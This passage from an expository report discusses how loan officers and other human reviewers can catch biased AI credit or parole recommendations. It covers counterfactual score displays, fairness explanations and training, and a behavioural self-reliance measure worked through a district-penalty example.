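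For a disputed variable, the lender can do the check for the officer by showing the score with that variable changed. The screen would read "Score: 8. With an address outside the district: 11." Comments from the experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggest why this could help. One participant, already warned of the bias, agreed that a woman would repay late, reasoning that she had more negatives than positives. Without the bar for gender, the positives would have outweighed the negatives, but the participant had not worked this out. Another participant did a rough version of the single-variable test and overrode a "late" prediction for a woman after seeing that the model expected a man with the same occupation to repay on time.

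Direct evidence for such a display is weaker. The review of medical imaging describes a randomised study of 118 people in which counterfactual explanations did better than two kinds of feature attribution on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't medical experts, and those measures don't show whether someone would notice a wrong variable. The display would also miss proxies, as the single-variable test does.

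*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested another aid for reviewers, explanations based on a chosen fairness criterion, in simulated parole decisions. The explanations improved decisions slightly but had no significant effect on automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's advice too readily. The paper suggests that people may have moved towards the values built into the explanations. If so, an explanation that treats equal approval rates as fair could lead parole officers to different decisions than one that treats equal error rates as fair, and an expert might reject either criterion.

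Training is harder to assess from these experiments. Goyal and colleagues gave every participant a tutorial, so they can't show what effect it had. Their disclosures worked like a short briefing, and the most detailed one required participants to remember which colleges were women's colleges, which some couldn't do. A label beside the college would have made this unnecessary. A lender could similarly label the district as disputed on the officer's screen.

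The theoretical case is strongest for giving reviewers facts that the model lacks, as the job contracts show, but this works only if reviewers can use those facts. Guo and colleagues suggest a way to test whether they can. The lender records officers' decisions before showing them the AI's output, then checks whether those decisions improve predictions of repayment based on the model's inputs. If they do, the officers have useful information that the model lacks. Otherwise, their overrides are unlikely to improve accuracy, although officers may still have good ethical or legal reasons to override.

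### Finding where a reviewer goes wrong

Asking reviewers how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for such tests. Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much the professionals said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it.

Casolin and colleagues describe a measure based on behaviour instead. People decide once without the AI and again after seeing its advice, and the measure counts how often they stand by a correct decision:

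self-reliance = correct first decisions kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first decisions followed by wrong advice

To apply this to the district, the lender has to decide what counts as a correct decision, which could be the one the model would make without the three-point penalty. Suppose officers approve 45 of the 60 residents refused each month because of the penalty before seeing the score, and still approve 18 of those 45 after seeing it. Their self-reliance is 18 ÷ 45, or 0.4.

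The lender can then ask why officers gave up the 27 approvals. Officers who didn't know that the model had counted the district need a clearer display. Officers who knew and thought the penalty was reasonable disagree with the credit expert, and a better explanation of the model may not change their minds. Those who thought it was wrong but refused the loan anyway may need the lender to tell them that they are allowed to overrule the model.
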